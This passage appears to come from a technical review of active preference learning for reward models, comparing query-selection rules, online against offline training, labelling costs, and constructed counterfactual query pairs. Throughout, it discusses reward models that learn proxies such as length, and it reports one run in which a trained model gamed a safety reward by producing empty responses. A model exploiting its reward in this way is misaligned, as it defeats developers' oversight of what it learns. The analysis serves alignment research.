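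Clarke concluded that selection beats random choice when the reward takes many labels to learn and informative behaviour is common enough to appear among the candidates. In the lava task, there is an 18% chance that ten random pairs include a clip that reaches the goal. If only one clip in a thousand reached it, that chance would fall to 2%, and even a perfect acquisition rule would rarely have such a clip to choose. Similarly, selection can save many labels only if conflicting pairs are rare, but the rarer they are, the more candidates the learner has to search.

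Later experiments on control tasks fit this account. Using a simulated running robot, Shin and colleagues varied how many labels on randomly chosen pairs the committee started with. Choosing later pairs by disagreement always beat choosing them at random, but its lead was largest with 50 starting labels. They suggest that 25 were too few to train the committee and that 100 were nearly enough to learn the reward without selection. In *LEMUR* (2026), choosing the most uncertain pairs from ten times as many candidates gave a modest gain, and clip length mattered more than which clips the learner chose. When Zhou and Biyik used crowdworkers' labels, selection didn't improve any of their methods.

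### Spreading queries across prompts

In language models, Gleave and Irving found no benefit from selection on comparisons of Reddit summaries. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, returned to the same data and blamed near-copies in the large batches of queries. Their method, BAL-PM, therefore adds a second term to the score:

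score = information gain + β × entropy of the chosen prompts,

where β sets the balance between the two terms. The entropy is high when the prompts chosen so far are spread widely across the language model's *embedding space*, in which each text is a list of numbers and similar texts lie close together. Leaving out constants, a prompt's contribution is

log D − ψ(n + 1)/d.

D is twice the distance from the prompt to its k-th nearest neighbour, n is the number of already chosen prompts within a distance of D/2, and d is the number of dimensions. ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. An isolated prompt has a large D, so it starts with a high score. The first chosen prompt nearby lowers the score by 1/d, the second by 1/(2d) and the third by 1/(3d). The learner updates n after every choice, so it can spread out a batch without retraining.

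The committee consisted of small networks on top of a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. The training data held only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so the same Reddit post appeared in six or seven pairs on average. Melo and colleagues measured the probability the reward model assigned to human choices on 50,719 other Reddit comparisons and on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries.

BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to do equally well on Reddit, and 68% fewer on news. Choosing by information gain alone saved no labels on Reddit, although it helped on news. Only about 70% of the prompts in its batches were distinct, compared with nearly all of BAL-PM's. BAL-PM also beat three rules that reduce duplication by drawing pairs at random with probabilities based on their information gain. BAL-PM's saving on Reddit stayed at 31% to 33% when the frozen model had 70 or 140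 billion parameters.

BAL-PM's committee members all use the same frozen language model, so they share even more than Gleave and Irving's did, and the saving didn't require a more diverse committee. Melo and colleagues found that both terms of the score, entropy and information gain, contributed to the saving. But the entropy term depends only on the prompt, so two pairs of answers to the same question get the same entropy score, even if the correct answer is the shorter one in the first pair and the longer one in the second. Only information gain can favour the first pair, where length and correctness conflict, and on Reddit information gain alone was no better than chance. Much of the saving may therefore come from covering more subjects.

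### Design criteria on the last layer

D-optimal design chooses comparisons that vary in their responses as well as their prompts. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compared it with uncertainty sampling, BatchBALD, random choice and other rules, eight in all. The prompts came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, and the responses came from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A small network learned the reward from the embeddings, and the design rule used the outputs of the network's last hidden layer as features.

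D-optimal design and a variant that counts the information in earlier labels did best on both datasets, and their results varied less from round to round. Both did better with batches of 125 labels than with batches of 1,000. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts helped every rule, and it helped uncertainty sampling the most.

There are too many possible batches to check every one, so Shen and colleagues start from the whole candidate set, calculate how much the determinant would fall if each pair in turn counted slightly less, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. This favours rare kinds of pair. Suppose correctness and length each differ by one unit in every pair, pointing the same way in 95 pairs and opposite ways in 5, and every prediction is 0.5. Each conflicting pair then scores 1/5 and each agreeing pair 1/95, so the conflicting pairs rank first by a factor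 of 19. No committee has to disagree about them, but the network's features must register both correctness and length. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on informative embeddings.

The labels came from existing reward models instead of people, which made it affordable to test on 500 responses to each of 2,000 prompts. But if the labelling model rewards length, a reward model that copies it gets a perfect score.

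### Weighting uncertainty by closeness to a tie

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design uses labels to reduce uncertainty that can't change a prediction. Suppose the learner is confident that response A leads by between 1 and 5 points on one pair, and by between −0.5 and 0.7 points on another. The first range is over three times as wide, but A wins everywhere in it, so only the second pair's winner is in doubt.

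They assume a linear reward with weights w on known features, so the reward difference on a pair is w·Δφ. The learner can put the same pair to several people, and it must end up predicting the right winner on every pair in the pool, with probability at least 1 − δ. The task is to decide what share of the queries each pair should get. Let H be the average information per label under those shares, using the matrix p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ from D-optimal design. The uncertainty about a pair's reward difference is then proportional to √(Δφᵀ H⁻¹ Δφ), and Zhao and Jun choose the shares that minimise

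the maximum over pairs of √(Δφᵀ H⁻¹ Δφ) / |w·Δφ|.

*G-optimal design*, a classical relative of D-optimal design, minimises the largest value of the numerator alone. Dividing by the reward difference means that only nearly tied pairs need precise estimates.

The learner doesn't know w, so the full algorithm approximates these shares in rounds:

1. It collects warm-up labels and makes a first estimate of w.
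2. It computes the best shares under the current estimate, queries pairs in those proportions and estimates w again.
3. It drops every pair whose estimated reward difference exceeds a threshold, halves the threshold and returns to step 2 until no pairs remain.
4. It repeats all the queries from step 2 to get fresh labels, and fits the final reward model to those alone.

The last step doubles the number of labels from the main rounds. Zhao and Jun include it because their confidence bound doesn't hold for labels whose selection depended on earlier answers.

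Let ρ* be the square of the smallest possible value of the maximum. The main term in the number of labels is proportional to ρ*, up to logarithmic factors, so it is small when most preferences are clear and large when near-ties are hard to resolve. Earlier guarantees for this kind of problem covered only the worst case. Zhao and Jun also prove that no method with the same reliability can use far fewer labels. If reward differences go up to 3, every such method needs at least about 0.36 ρ* ln(1/(2.4δ)) labels on average.

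But the bound's other terms make it too large to use for deciding how many labels to collect. With 100 features, a pool of 1,000 pairs and a 5% chance of failure, the warm-up alone would take over 200 million labels. In simulations, Zhao and Jun instead used a warm-up of five labels per feature.

For practical use they propose a greedy rule, which queries the pair with the highest value of

half-width of the confidence interval − |estimated reward difference|.

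The first pair in the example has a half-width of 2 and an estimated difference of 3, so it scores −1. The second has a half-width of 0.6 and an estimated difference of 0.1, so it scores 0.5 and is chosen for the query. A score is positive only when the interval includes zero.

The greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a G-optimal rule. Suppose a pool has 100 pairs that share no features, 99 with a reward difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the greedy rule needs 200 labels, while a G-optimal rule needs 10,000 because it gives every pair about as many labels as the hardest one requires.

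Because the goal is to get every winner right, half of those 200 labels go to one pair on which people would choose the better response only 52.5% of the time. This is a poor use of labels for exposing a proxy, since a reward model that misjudges a near-tie does little harm.

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's human preference data, using a linear reward on embeddings from a frozen 2-billion-parameter model. The learner queried 50 pairs at a time, and they averaged results over 50 runs, each with a new random split into training and test pairs. The greedy rule was consistently more accurate than random choice and four other selection rules. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. The greedy score combines these two methods. Its first term resembles the D-optimal criterion, and its second favours near-ties,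 which uncertainty sampling also selects.

They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. On average, the greedy rule beat all five alternatives at three label budgets with both judges. Its lead over D-optimal design was smaller, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

The features determine whether the greedy rule would query a conflicting pair. If the labels so far come only from pairs where correctness and length agree, a linear model with both features has a wide interval for a conflicting pair. The interval includes zero, so the rule selects the pair. If the embedding records length well but correctness hardly at all, the interval will exclude zero in favor of the longer answer, and the rule will skip the pair. Zhao and Jun's guarantee excludes this case by assuming that the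 features can express the true reward exactly.

### Gains from active learning in general

Results from ordinary classification give some idea of how far to trust these savings. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, tested well-regarded selection rules on three image datasets. Selection raised accuracy, averaged over the course of labelling, by only 1% to 4% relative to random choice. Pretraining and altered copies of the training images raised it by up to 60%. Some selection rules still gave a small improvement when combined with those methods.

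A small gain in accuracy can mean a large saving in labels. If accuracy rises by one point each time the number of labels doubles, a selection rule that adds one point halves the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy.

The gains are also inconsistent. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier comparisons that contradict one another. In experiments by Evans and colleagues (2013), random choice beat most selection rules 89% of the time. When Lu and colleagues (2023) repeated a large benchmark, more than half of the rules had no significant advantage over random choice. The survey attributes the contradictions to the many settings researchers fix arbitrarily, such as the datasets, the batch size and the starting labels. Gonsior and colleagues ran over 4.6 million combinations and found that even the choice of software implementation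 for a given rule had a surprising influence. BAL-PM's 33% saving on Reddit was consistent across three sizes of language model, but it comes from one dataset and one research group.

### What held-out accuracy hides

Even a reliable gain in accuracy may not show whether a reward model relies on a proxy. Zhao and Jun drew their test pairs at random from the same dataset as their training pairs, so any correlation between length and quality is equally strong in both. Suppose again that correctness and length agree on 95% of pairs, and that people choose the correct response 80% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of three reward models on test sets with different shares of conflicting pairs.

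| What the reward model follows | 5% conflicting | 50% conflicting | 100% conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, without errors | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Correctness, with errors on 10% of pairs | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Length | 77% | 50% | 20% |

On a random split, the reward for length scores within three points of a perfect judge of correctness and higher than an imperfect one. If selected queries moved a reward model from the third row (length) to the second (the imperfect judge), they would have done what a developer wants. But held-out accuracy would fall from 77% to 74%, and a researcher who saw only accuracy would conclude that selection had failed.

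Testing on a different subject doesn't necessarily expose a proxy. Melo and colleagues' news test shows that BAL-PM's reward models work beyond Reddit, but if people also prefer longer summaries of news articles, a reward for length will pass both tests. Scores from other reward models, as in the best-of-eight test, have a similar weakness because those models may reward the same proxy. Zhao and Jun's theory sets a stricter standard than their experiments, since it requires the right winner on every pair in the pool, including the conflicting ones.

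Researchers could report accuracy on conflicting pairs separately. If 5% of the Reddit test comparisons conflicted, there would be about 2,500 such pairs, enough to measure accuracy to within about two percentage points. These pairs are hard to find, however. Taking all the pairs in which the shorter response won would mostly collect label noise. In the example, people pick a short wrong answer over a long correct one in 19% of all pairs, and a short correct answer over a long wrong one in only 4%. A perfect judge of correctness would therefore agree with the human choice on 17% of the pairs collected this way. Mathematics questions with known answers avoid this problem, because a program can identify the conflicting pairs without using the human choices.

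## Does selection save labels while the language model itself is being trained?

A fixed pool holds the same pairs however much the reward model changes. But developers often use *online* training, in which they collect labels while the language model is still training. The current model writes responses, people compare them, and the labels affect what the next version writes. In *offline* training, developers collect all the labels before they start training the language model.

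Three studies from 2026 tested selection in online training or a similar setting. One reported a tenfold saving in labels. Another found that choosing pairs by uncertainty produced a worse language model than choosing them at random, and the third found no consistent benefit. Much of this conflict comes from differences in what the studies compared.

### Early gains

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, added selection to DPO. Although DPO uses no separate reward model, the language model it trains implies a reward for every response:

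r̂(x, y) = λ log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model writes response y to prompt x, p₀ is that probability before DPO, and λ is again the penalty for departing from the original model. The implied reward is positive for responses that training has made more likely.

Their rule queries the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward, where the model is most confident. They choose these pairs because DPO weights each labelled pair by the probability that the implied reward gave to the losing response. If the difference is 3 points, the weight is 0.95 when the person prefers the response with the lower implied reward and 0.05 when they prefer the other. A label on a confident pair therefore changes the model a lot if the model ranked the pair wrongly, but very little if the ranking was correct.

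GPT-4 supplied the labels, and the two language models had about 800 million parameters each. On film reviews, training on 256 selected labels gave a win rate of 82% against the original model, compared with 76% for 256 labels chosen at random. With 768 labels, the win rates were 90% and 88%. On Reddit summaries, selection raised the win rate by four points with 512 labels. Choosing prompts on which the model's responses had high entropy did about as well as random choice, but combining entropy with confidence gave the best result on film reviews, 92%.

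This rule would be a poor way to find conflicting pairs. A model that rewards length is equally confident whether the longer answer is the correct one or the wrong one. If 5% of pairs conflict, about 5% of the pairs it is confident about will too.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) reported a much larger saving in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. They kept the language model fixed and trained only a reward model. For each prompt, the language model wrote 100 responses and the learner picked two to compare. At test time, the reward model chose the best of 100 new responses. A larger reward model simulated the human answers, with enough noise that it gave the same answer twice only about 62% of the time.

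Their best rule was *double Thompson sampling*. It draws a committee member at random and takes the response that member scores highest, then keeps drawing members until one scores a different response highest. A person then compares the two responses. This rule matched the performance that random choice reached with 30,000 labels, using about a tenth as many.

The rule that Dwaracherla and colleagues call infomax picks the pair with the greatest variance in predicted preference. It did very well at first but later fell far behind. They suggest that it kept using labels on responses that the reward model could already identify as poor. Double Thompson sampling compares only responses that some ensemble member ranks first. If some members reward correctness and others reward length, their top-ranked responses are likely to form a conflicting pair.

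### Committees inside one network

The committee in that study had ten small reward heads on one frozen language model. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) defines an *epistemic neural network* as a network with an extra input, the *epistemic index* z, which the learner draws at random. Each value of z gives one consistent set of predictions, and changing z changes the predictions wherever the data don't determine them. The committee is a simple case in which z is a number from 1 to 10 that picks the head.

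The index lets the network predict several answers jointly, which distinguishes uncertainty about the reward from noise in people's answers. The earlier committee of four, split between correctness and length, gives response A a probability of 0.5 on both the strong conflict and the matched pair. After one person picks A, the probability that a second person also picks A rises to 0.82 on the strong conflict but stays at 0.5 on the matched pair.

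Osband and colleagues' design, the *epinet*, is a small network that takes z and a large network's internal features as input. In an image classification test, it made better joint predictions than a committee of 100 separate networks, with fewer parameters than two of them. Estimating uncertainty therefore doesn't have to take much computation, even for a large model.

### The tenfold saving

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, moved this approach to online training at Google DeepMind. They trained a language model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, one label per prompt, and compared four procedures:

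- Offline training collects all the labels on responses from the original model, then trains a reward model and finally the language model.
- Periodic training repeats this every 25,600 labels, each time with responses from the latest language model.
- Online training updates both models after every 64 labels. The language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the learner asks about two of them at random.
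- Online training with selection also writes 16 responses, but asks about the pair on which 100 reward heads differ most. The measure is the variance of their predicted probabilities.

Each head adds the outputs of two small networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns from the labels. The fixed part keeps the heads different wherever labels haven't pulled them together. All 100 heads take the same internal representation of the text as input, so none of them can use information that it leaves out.

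With selection, online training needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. This tenfold saving combines the effects of selection, continuous model updates, and a change that keeps online training stable. With earlier online methods, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to the training signal for every response.

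Comparing the two online procedures isolates the effect of selection, since both choose from 16 responses written by the current model. In the published curves, plain online training does much better than offline training, and selection improves on it further, but the paper doesn't quantify the improvement from selection. The savings from online training and selection multiply, so if plain online training had needed 50,000 labels to reach the same win rate, online training would account for a factor of 4 and selection for a factor of 2.5. The procedure with selection also used a larger reward head, but Asghari and colleagues found that such a head didn't help the other procedures.

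The paper also projects a thousandfold saving: a million labels with selection would do as well as a billion offline. This is an extrapolation from curves of the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^−b,

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted separately for each procedure. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large with selection as in offline training. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving would be about 230-fold. The projection for offline training also runs to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used, and the formula assumes that the win rate approaches 100% without levelling off first.

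A reward model simulated all the human preference labels in these runs and also measured the win rates. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

### When the language model stops writing the alternatives

Online training changes the pairs available for selection. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that this can keep a learner from getting the comparisons it needs. Suppose there are three possible responses, one worth 1 point and two worth nothing, and the learner doesn't know how the two poor ones compare with the good one. Some online methods are optimistic, meaning that they favour responses that might turn out to be good, so they write the two poor ones more often. They then compare these with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the good one.

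For one such method, Li and Yan show that this happens with probability at least 16%, and that the learner can stay stuck for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward divided by λ. With a largest reward of 1 and λ = 0.05, that is over 200 million rounds. To avoid this, they compare a response from the current language model with one from the previous version. The comparison then reduces the same uncertainty that leads the current model to favour a response.

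Asghari and colleagues' rule scores the pair as a whole, so it wouldn't choose two poor responses that all the heads score equally. But it can choose only from responses the current model writes. Suppose the original model writes a short correct answer one time in ten and a long wrong one otherwise. A set of 16 responses then includes a short correct answer 81% of the time. If the reward model overrates the long answers by one point, ideal training at λ = 0.2 cuts the odds of a short answer by a factor of 148. Only about 1% of prompts then have a short correct answer among their 16 responses, so there are almost no conflicting pairs to select.

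Online training can also help expose a proxy. As the language model exaggerates length, it writes responses longer than any in the original data, and people may start to reject them. It is uncertain whether those labels would correct the reward in time. In the robot experiments by Tien and colleagues, 50 rounds of labels on newly trained behaviour failed to correct it.

### Choosing pairs with a large quality gap

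In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used selection to build datasets for training language models afterwards. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 language models (0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters) each wrote a response. A committee of 20 reward heads scored the responses, a selection rule picked two, and a large language model judged which was better. The researchers then used each finished dataset to train a new reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model with DPO.

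They estimated each response's reward as the average of the heads' scores, r, with an uncertainty σ, the standard deviation of those scores. Their uncertainty rule, InfoMax, picks the pair with the widest confidence interval for the predicted preference. They also propose DeltaUCB, which picks the pair with the largest optimistic quality gap,

(r(A) + βσ(A)) − (r(B) − βσ(B)),

where β sets how much uncertainty counts. The idea comes from earlier work suggesting that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for fine-tuning than how good either one is.

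The table shows gains over the starting model on a reward model benchmark and on the average of four language model benchmarks. The last two columns give the judge's average scores, from 1 to 5, for the winning and losing responses.

| Rule | Reward benchmark | Fine-tuning average | Winner's score | Loser's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.046 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| InfoMax | 0.297 | 0.016 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
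| Double Thompson sampling | 0.224 | 0.023 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.339 | 0.120 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.100 | 0.137 | 4.55 | 2.92 |

InfoMax beat random choice by 0.019 on the reward benchmark, just within the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise. On three other sets of prompts, it was ahead on two, by 0.021 and 0.031, and behind on the third by 0.054. For fine-tuning, it did worse than random choice on all four sets.

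The scores suggest why. The strongest models nearly always wrote good answers, so the committee's uncertainty about them was low. Small, older models were erratic, so InfoMax selected them most often. DPO then trained the language model to imitate winning answers that were mediocre. Double Thompson sampling instead compared two strong responses, which left little contrast to learn from.

DeltaUCB's advantage in fine-tuning looks solid. The language model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 of its pairs than with 60,000 random ones. Over five new runs, DeltaUCB's average gain was 0.101, still more than twice that of random choice. But about two-thirds of its lead in the table came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which estimates how much people would like the responses. The lead may also depend on the training method, since large sets of random pairs worked much better with two alternatives to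 DPO than with DPO.

On the reward benchmark, DeltaUCB's advantage is less certain. It averaged 0.282 over the five runs, almost the same as the 0.278 for random choice. The original 0.339 is about five standard deviations above the five-run average, so the gap is more likely due to a difference in settings than to luck. DeltaUCB beat random choice on all four sets of prompts, but by only 0.023 on two of them.

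DeltaQwen, in the last row of the table, complicates any claim about saving labels because it gave the best fine-tuning result without any labels. It always pairs a response from a model with 32 billion parameters with one from a model with 0.6 billion, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. Since the label on such a pair is easy to guess, much of the benefit of a large quality gap must come from which responses the language model is trained on. But a reward model trained only on these pairs did poorly on the reward benchmark, so it learned much less about judging responses in general.

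Whether DeltaUCB favours conflicting pairs depends on β. Suppose two heads give a correct response 2.2 points and the other two give a long response 2.2 points. When response A is both correct and long and B is neither, all four heads score A 2.2 points higher, so there is no uncertainty. In a conflicting pair, where only A is correct and only B is long, each response averages 1.1 points with a standard deviation of 1.1. The optimistic gap for this pair is 2.2 at β = 1, the same as for the first pair, and 4.4 at β = 2, so DeltaUCB selects the conflicting pair at β = 2. In the study, β = 1 worked best for training reward models and β = 2 for fine-tuning. If all four heads reward length, there is no uncertainty and the two pairs score the same at any β.

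### No consistent gain

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested selection in online DPO on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They used the combined rule from Muldrew and colleagues, which first chooses prompts with high entropy and then pairs with a large difference in implied reward. The rule relies on one model's uncertainty about what to write and its confidence about which response is better, rather than on a committee.

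They report results for 27 combinations of task, language model and labeller. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 and selection in 10, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. When models from the GPT-5 family supplied the labels, random choice won all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 percentage points. But with labels from a reward model called Skywork, selection won all three comparisons on general instructions.

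Selection sometimes prevented a collapse in benchmark scores. When the task was to avoid harmful answers, one small model lost an average of 10 to 12 points on standard benchmarks under random choice with two of the labellers, and almost nothing under selection. Each average comes from three runs, and only some runs collapsed. But on general instructions, another model lost 9 points under selection and gained 1 under random choice.

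Oh and colleagues argue that modern language models already contain most of the knowledge they need, so almost any sample of their own responses is informative enough. Earlier work is consistent with this. Muldrew and colleagues used the same rule on older and smaller models with at most 768 labels, and on film reviews their simpler confidence rule had lost most of its lead by 768 labels. Oh and colleagues trained on datasets of 10,000 examples, where selection may have had little left to add.

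### What selection costs

In the same study, selection made one cycle of querying and training take 20.2 times as long, 181 seconds instead of 9. Most of the extra work is writing and scoring responses that nobody will label.

The dataset study by Melikidze and colleagues has a similar ratio. Generating 30 responses to every prompt took about 600 hours of GPU time, and running the selection took another 32. Random choice would need only two responses per prompt, or roughly 40 hours. The difference is about 35 seconds of GPU time for each of the 60,000 labels. A pool of ten models, the five largest and the five smallest, performed competitively with all 30, so developers could cut much of this GPU time.

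In the Google DeepMind study, selection adds little computation. The reward heads increase the number of parameters by less than 5%, and plain online training already generates 16 responses per prompt.

Whether selection saves money depends on the price of a label. Suppose a GPU costs $3 an hour and each of Oh and colleagues' cycles produces only one label, the worst case for selection. The extra 172 seconds then cost 14 cents. If a human comparison costs $1, selection breaks even when it reduces the number of labels by about an eighth. If a language model supplies labels at a tenth of a cent each, selection has to cut their number 18-fold. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took nearly two minutes per comparison, and with annotators like them, even a small reduction in labels would cover the computing cost.

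### Why the results conflict

The studies differ most in their baselines. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold figure, from Google DeepMind, compares offline training with a method that combines selection and online training. The other two studies compare selected pairs with random ones in an otherwise identical procedure. Measured that way, the Google DeepMind saving is smaller, but its size is unknown.

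The null result is also weak evidence about committees, because the rule that Oh and colleagues tested doesn't use one. InfoMax does, and it resembles the Google DeepMind rule, but the two can give very different results because InfoMax measures the uncertainty in each response's score separately. Suppose four heads give response A scores of 1, 1, 5 and 5 and response B scores of 0, 0, 4 and 4. Every head puts A ahead by one point, so the variance of the predicted preference is zero. InfoMax, with β = 1, would still calculate a range of 5% to 99% for A's chance of winning. Melikidze and colleagues add a training term that discourages heads from drifting apart like this, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

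Which models write the candidate responses matters at least as much. When one language model writes all 16 responses, the heads disagree about things that model might say. But if the responses come from 30 models of very different sizes, the heads disagree most about the erratic responses, and a label on two poor responses from a small model is of little use for training a much better model.

The studies also use the labels differently, and this may explain more than any other difference. With DPO, the language model learns directly from the pair that a person labels. That pair has to be both informative about the reward and useful for training the language model, and the results for InfoMax and DeltaUCB show that these can be different pairs. Asghari and colleagues largely separate the two uses. They choose queries by disagreement and train the reward model on the answers. The language model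 then learns partly from the queried pair but mostly from the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest. This second step selects by quality gap and needs no further labels.

Double Thompson sampling fits the same explanation. It did best when the labels were used to train a reward model to pick the best of 100 responses, because that task requires comparing the top candidates. It did worse than random choice when the selected pairs were used to train a language model through DPO.

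All three studies used simulated labellers, which could make selection look better than it would with human labellers. A reward model doesn't get tired or confused, but people may also find it hard to judge the pairs on which a committee disagrees. In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, the most informative pair for a sentiment question was "positive" against "Neutral", which is easy to judge. In another, both responses gave the same correct answer to a question about an article, but one explained it in bullet points and the other used quotations. A person's choice between those two could reflect reasoning, formatting or taste.

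### What the win rates leave out

None of the three studies measured whether selection made a model rely less on a proxy. Asghari and colleagues scored the language model with the same simulated labeller used to train it, so if that labeller favours length, learning to favour length from fewer labels would count as a saving. The paper includes one mathematics problem where selection led to a short correct answer and offline training led to a long wrong one, but one example can't establish a pattern.

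Melikidze and colleagues' benchmarks include school mathematics, where a longer answer gets no credit unless it is right. DeltaUCB gained 0.040 on this benchmark, while random choice gained 0.024 and InfoMax gained 0.011. This suggests that DeltaUCB didn't only improve style. But the benchmark doesn't show whether the model still prefers a long wrong answer to a short right one, and DeltaUCB's gain was far smaller than the 0.281 it gained on AlpacaEval 2.

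Oh and colleagues came closest to detecting a proxy, because they checked general ability alongside the win rate. In one run, they trained a small model against a reward model designed to judge safety. The small model's responses averaged 206 characters at the start and 59 after 200 steps. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, and the win rate had risen from 50% to over 70%.

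## Is it better to construct a distinguishing query than to search for one?

A learner can select a conflicting pair only if one already exists. A fixed pool may contain very few, and a language model may stop writing them as it trains. In *query synthesis*, the learner or a developer instead constructs a pair on which the reward hypotheses disagree.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses a dataset with the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" added to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. In 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of pairs, only the rejected response has the phrase. These are the pairs where a reward for the phrase conflicts with a reward for quality. A learner that searches the pool has to find them, but a developer who suspects that the phrase is being rewarded can create one every time by deleting the phrase from a good response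 and adding it to a bad one.

### When a pool is good enough

Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, compares the two approaches for linear classifiers, which include linear reward models with perfectly consistent judges. With n features, a learner that can construct any query needs about n log(1/ε) labels to reach error ε, up to factors of log n, however the real pairs are distributed. A learner with an unlimited pool can nearly match this if the pool meets two conditions:

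- Every mix of feature differences has some chance of appearing, at least approximately. The order of the two responses doesn't matter.
- No fixed share of the pairs lies exactly on a plane through the origin.

If either condition fails, a learner that chooses queries from a pool can need on the order of 1/ε labels, while one that constructs them needs log(1/ε). In the earlier circle of 1,000 pairs, response A always led by one unit on correctness, and ruling out every rival reward took 1,000 labels. If the learner can instead construct pairs in which A is only slightly more correct, while length and confidence differ by a full unit in any direction it chooses, it can make about half of the rivals predict B while the correctness reward still predicts A. Ten such queries are then enough to identify the right reward.

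Preference data can easily break both conditions. If the correct response is always the longer one, every mix in which correctness and length conflict is missing. If answers are simply right or wrong, all pairs with two right answers have a correctness difference of zero, so they lie on one plane. Sharma notes that many pools that break a condition are still easy to learn from, but the guarantee no longer covers them.

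A real pool is also finite. For three or more features and any pool size fixed in advance, Sharma constructs a distribution that meets both conditions but still requires on the order of 1/ε labels. Informative pairs exist but are so rare that the pool almost certainly contains none.

Another of Sharma's results favours construction. The labelled pairs can come from a different source than the pairs the model will be used on, as long as the labelled source meets the first condition and the other source meets the second. A model can therefore learn a reward for real pairs from artificial ones, if people judge both by the same linear reward and make no mistakes.

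### Editing one feature

The simplest way to construct a query is to take a response and change one feature. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) defines the goal as *counterfactual invariance*. For example, a reward model is invariant to length if changing only a response's length would not change its score.

The developer has to name the feature. In the tests described earlier, Bharadwaj and colleagues named five. After exaggerating a feature, they had a language model rewrite the result back to a plain version and compared the two rewrites, because people might otherwise have reacted to quirks that any rewriting introduces. Participants saw a question and both versions, picked one or declared a tie, and explained their choice. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

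On these pairs, the correlation between having more of the feature and being chosen averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The models' training data partly explains this. When only one response used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have amplified these modest preferences.

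To correct the models, the researchers added a feature to responses that people had rejected, and kept the original winner as the winner. The resulting pairs set the feature against the human preference by construction, and need no new human labels. After training on them, the models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models hadn't favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so the training overcorrected. A developer could avoid this by first collecting human labels on a few edited pairs for each feature.

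### Editing the intended feature instead

A developer who can't list the proxies may still be able to say what makes an answer good. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list qualities such as factual accuracy, then rewrite answers to be better or worse on one of them. The rewriting instructions determine which version should be preferred.

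An edit for accuracy may also change the length, so the method adds a second kind of pair. It places two answers under an unrelated question, where neither is any use, and labels them a tie. If the reward model scores them Δ points apart, the loss is

½ ln(1 + e^Δ) + ½ ln(1 + e^−Δ),

which is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. Training therefore discourages the model from rewarding length when length is one of the few differences left. The researchers also kept only the constructed pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about, so the method combines construction with selection.

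Adding constructed pairs to the training data of a 9-billion-parameter model, trained on pairwise comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, raised its RewardBench accuracy from 79.1% to 85.5%. An earlier method that also adds artificial pairs reached 83.5%. Most of the new method's advantage over the earlier one came from safety questions, and it scored lower on difficult chat questions, 65.8% against 69.2%. With a version of the model that reads both responses together, the new method was more accurate than the earlier one on 21 of 23 kinds of harmless alteration, such as paraphrasing or added punctuation. No people judged the constructed pairs, so the results depend on how the language model rates quality.

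Edited pairs can also serve as probes. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, remove surface features such as formatting from the preferred response and measure how far its lead over the rejected one changes. If the average change is s, including a penalty whenever the lead reverses, the original pair gets the weight

max(0.1, 1 − s)

in training. A pair whose lead falls from 2 points to 1.7 keeps 70% of its weight, while one whose lead falls to −0.5 keeps only 10%.

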